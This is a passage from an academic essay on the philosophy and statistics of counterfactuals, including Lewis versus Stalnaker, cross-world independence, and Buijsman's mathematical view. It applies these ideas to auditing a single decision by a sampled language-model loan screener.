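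Ordinary speech gives Stalnaker some support, since people who deny that the coin would have landed heads usually seem to mean that it would not have. Lewis's main argument is about "might". He takes "it might have landed heads" to mean that it's false that it would not have. If one of the two "would" claims must be true, then a coin that might have landed heads would have, which is absurd. Stalnaker avoids this by holding that "might" typically expresses what is possible as far as we know.

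Alan Hájek uses "might" to reach a more radical conclusion in a widely discussed manuscript, *Most Counterfactuals Are False*. He argues that if a tossed coin might land tails, it's false that it would land heads. Likewise, it's false that a plate would fall if somebody let go of it, because quantum mechanics gives it a tiny chance of flying sideways. He also argues that most suppositions are too vague, since there are many ways to let go of a plate and some might lead to an unusual result. Hájek accepts many counterfactuals about chances, such as that the plate would very probably fall. Some critics reply that, in ordinary conversation, we can properly ignore these remote possibilities.

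At temperature 0, Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories give the same answer, since the closest worlds all contain the same program and the same edited form. Hájek's argument about vagueness still applies, because "if the form had said 'full-time'" doesn't specify capitalization or hyphenation. If the model approves "full-time" but denies "Full time", the claim that it would have approved the loan may be false. The auditor can avoid this by giving the exact text, and can account for the tiny chance of a hardware fault by adding "and the computer had worked properly" to the condition.

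A logged draw can also determine the counterfactual outcome, even if it came from a truly random physical source. In an example usually credited to Sidney Morgenbesser, somebody declines to bet on a coin, which then lands heads. Most people agree that he would have won if he had bet on heads, because his bet would not have affected the toss. Likewise, the wording of a form does not affect a separate source of noise. So if the logged draw is 0.55, the threshold rule would have approved the full-time form.

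But a log may not contain enough draws. Suppose the model writes a short explanation before its decision, and the original text has 40 tokens. In the replay, the explanation is longer and the decision comes at token 45. If the sampler uses a pseudo-random generator, its state determines the extra draws. But if it takes each number from physical noise when needed, draws 41 to 45 never happened. Suppose that, after the first 40 tokens, the model has a 0.60 chance of approving the loan. Lewis and Hájek would say that "the model would have approved the loan" and "the model would have denied the loan" are both false, while Stalnaker would call both indeterminate. All three could accept that there would have been a 0.60 chance of approval.

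If a screener uses a pseudo-random generator and keeps no log, there is a fact about what it would have answered, but nobody can find it out. The 0.43 for the threshold rule is then a reasonable degree of belief about that fact. Structural causal models fit Stalnaker's principle well, because Y_x(u) always has exactly one value.

### Assumptions that link two worlds

To calculate counterfactuals, researchers often assume that the exogenous factors for different variables are independent. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, object that this assumption is untestable and stronger than most purposes require. With it, researchers can also identify quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could identify. Richardson and Robins see this as breaking the connection between causal claims and experiments.

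The problem arises with nested counterfactuals, which combine two worlds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the example of Y(1, M₀), a patient's outcome with treatment if an intermediate factor M had the value it would have had without treatment. To observe this outcome, researchers would need to leave the patient untreated, note the value of M, and treat the same patient from the beginning.

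An invented example shows what can go wrong. A screener writes a note, "unstable" or "stable", and then makes its decision. Each run uses two fair coin flips, with heads standing for "unstable" and tails for "stable".

| Form | The note follows | The model denies the loan if the note matches |
|---|---|---|
| part-time | coin 1 | coin 2 |
| full-time | coin 2 | coin 1 |

An experimenter can choose the word and force the model to use either note, but the denial rate is always one half. Within each run, the note it would write by itself is also independent of its response to either forced note. Now we ask how it would have answered the part-time form with the note it would have written for the full-time form. If we assume independence across the two worlds, the usual formula is

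P(deny) = Σ_n P(deny | part-time, do(note = n)) × P(note = n | full-time)

which gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. But the full-time note follows coin 2, and the model denies a part-time form if the note matches coin 2. The correct probability is 1.

Replays with recorded coin flips could reveal this mistake, but no experiment with fresh flips could. The auditor runs the full-time form, copies its note, and inserts it into a run on the part-time form with the same flips. The model denies the loan every time. If independence held, ten denials in ten such replays would have a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. She needs to replay many different runs, because one replay gives the answer for one case but doesn't show whether two factors are independent.

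If the flips weren't recorded, the auditor may still be able to read the code. In an ordinary language model, the sampler uses a separate random number for each token, and the number at a given position is the same regardless of the prompt. If the generator's numbers behave as if they were independent, the assumption holds for a note and a decision of one token each. At temperature 0, she doesn't have to assume anything, because she can copy an activation from one run to another. An outsider with neither the code nor the logs is in the same position as a medical researcher.

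Richardson and Robins recommend models that need no assumptions of this kind. In their single-world intervention graphs, each assumption concerns what would happen under one joint intervention. They also see common ground with Dawid, whose more recent theory includes a variable for the treatment a person would have had without intervention. These models are enough to study average effects, but not to answer the applicant's question about one past decision.

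### Is it mathematics or causation?

Another objection applies to machines but not to patients. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine learning systems are abstract mathematical objects, so strictly speaking nothing inside them causes anything. Training fits a function to data, and researchers who explain an output want to understand that function. He also draws on philosophers who regard software as an abstract specification. The same program may run on two servers, so it can't be identical to the electrical activity in either.

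Buijsman doesn't conclude that the usual explanations are worthless. The output still depends on the input, and structural equations can describe this dependence. He finds that a change to the input can satisfy all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, apart from the word "cause".

The direction of explanation is harder for Buijsman to account for. We explain the denial by the word on the form, not the other way around. But counterfactuals can run in both directions, since a search for the nearest approved form starts with the output and can return a single input. He answers that a program specifies an order of execution. On any computer that runs it, the early steps affect the later ones, and overwriting the final result doesn't change the form.

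This solution relies on physical computers, and Buijsman's opponents start from them too. He quotes Adrian Erasmus and colleagues, who describe a network that analyses mammograms and treat feeding in the image and computing each layer as causal processes. Buijsman agrees that such processes take place on the chip, but thinks they aren't what researchers want to explain.

He may be right about a researcher who studies a model in general, but the applicant wants to know about one event, the denial a server produced on a certain day. An engineer could have changed that answer by overwriting a number in the server's memory. If rounding on a busy server turned an approval into a denial, the abstract function would still return an approval, so explaining the function wouldn't explain the applicant's denial. Buijsman recognises that the program and the machine are sure to match only when there are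 no bugs or malfunctions.

When the machine works correctly, the choice between the views makes no difference to the counterfactual. At temperature 0, f(full-time) = approve is a mathematical fact, and a run on the server gives the same result. If the draw r was logged, we can treat it as a second input and compute f(full-time, r). Without the log, we can compute the output for each possible draw, but we don't know which draw the server used.

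The applicant's counterfactual is possible even on the mathematical view. She asks about the value of the same function for a different input, and she could easily have given the model that input. A calculation couldn't have had a different result, and Buijsman adopts a theory that uses impossible worlds to deal with suppositions like "if 2 + 2 had been 5", but the applicant's question doesn't require impossible worlds.

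*Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau, 2025) explains what makes a set of equations causal in terms of structures of laws in which some quantities determine others and the exogenous factors are independent. Papineau rejects the idea that causation consists only of correlations. For example, the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in London are correlated because both have risen since 1800, but neither affects the other and they have no common cause. He extends his account to causation in single cases. A running screener seems to fit this account, because physical laws connect each step to the next and the generator's numbers don't depend on the form.

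### Beckers's compromise

In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, Dawid says he hasn't been able to escape counterfactuals, "which annoys me". In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers proposes a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume universal determinism or add variables that correspond to nothing real, but he also agrees with Pearl that we can still give counterfactuals a general meaning.

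His theory covers models that contain only real variables and are causally complete, meaning that they omit no relevant cause. Researchers usually need less than this, because, as Papineau notes, inferring causes from correlations requires them to include common causes but lets them omit many others. The sampler's draw affects only the answer, so an auditor can omit it when she estimates an average effect, but not when she asks about one decision.

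Pearl turns a probabilistic model into a deterministic one by adding background variables. Beckers argues that the variables needed for this don't always correspond to anything real. In a simple version of his example, a device's most basic state is 1, 2 or 3, and its output copies the state. Suppose our model records only whether the state is 1. If it isn't, the output could be 2 or 3, so we would need another variable to make the model deterministic. Beckers requires that the variables in a model can take any combination of values, so the new variable would need at least two possible values even when the state is 1. But state 1 can't be divided further, so nothing in the device would differ between those values. A deterministic device can therefore have a correct probabilistic model that no added real variable would make deterministic.

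For such descriptions, he gives each possible setting of a variable's causes its own outcome variable, and makes these variables independent. For the loan screener, Y_part is "deny" with probability 0.7, Y_full is "deny" with probability 0.4, and the form determines which of them becomes the answer. The denial of the part-time form reveals Y_part but tells us nothing about Y_full:

P(Y_full = approve | X = part-time, Y = deny) = P(Y_full = approve) = 0.60

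This result is the same as under the simple semantics and under Galhotra and Halpern's independence assumption, and Beckers proves that the three approaches agree on ordinary counterfactuals. However, his earlier and later theories can assign different probabilities to combinations of counterfactuals. For the denied applicant, one such combination is "with 'full-time' it would have approved the loan, and with 'full-time' it would have denied the loan". The earlier theory treats the two halves as separate statements, so the combination gets 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The later theory gives it 0, as a structural causal model does.

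Beckers points out that Dawid himself suggested this kind of independence in 2000, for models that include all the relevant real factors. The assumption links different worlds, so no ordinary experiment can test it. Beckers responds that outcomes that didn't happen aren't real, and that independence is a formal way of making them irrelevant.

Beckers finds support in an example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, who compare playing Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun and a seven-chamber gun. They treat the two outcomes as independent. That makes sense if each gun has its own spin, but the loan screener is more like a single spin that determines the result for both guns. Its generator has a real state, which we can include in the model by Beckers's own standards. Including it makes the model deterministic, and he says he fully agrees with Pearl about realistic deterministic models.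 The 0.60 is then correct only if we deliberately ignore the generator, as he recommends for language models. His compromise is more useful for draws that never took place, such as the missing physical noise for tokens 41 to 45.

A revised version of *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) warns against using Beckers's earlier counterfactuals to make policy. In its example, they could wrongly suggest that tossing a coin is a good way to decide future relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg. On his account, a toss keeps its actual result if nothing that affects it has changed, but the next toss could go either way. An auditor could make the same mistake with Pearl's counterfactuals by treating what a logged draw shows about the applicant's last form as a forecast for her next one.
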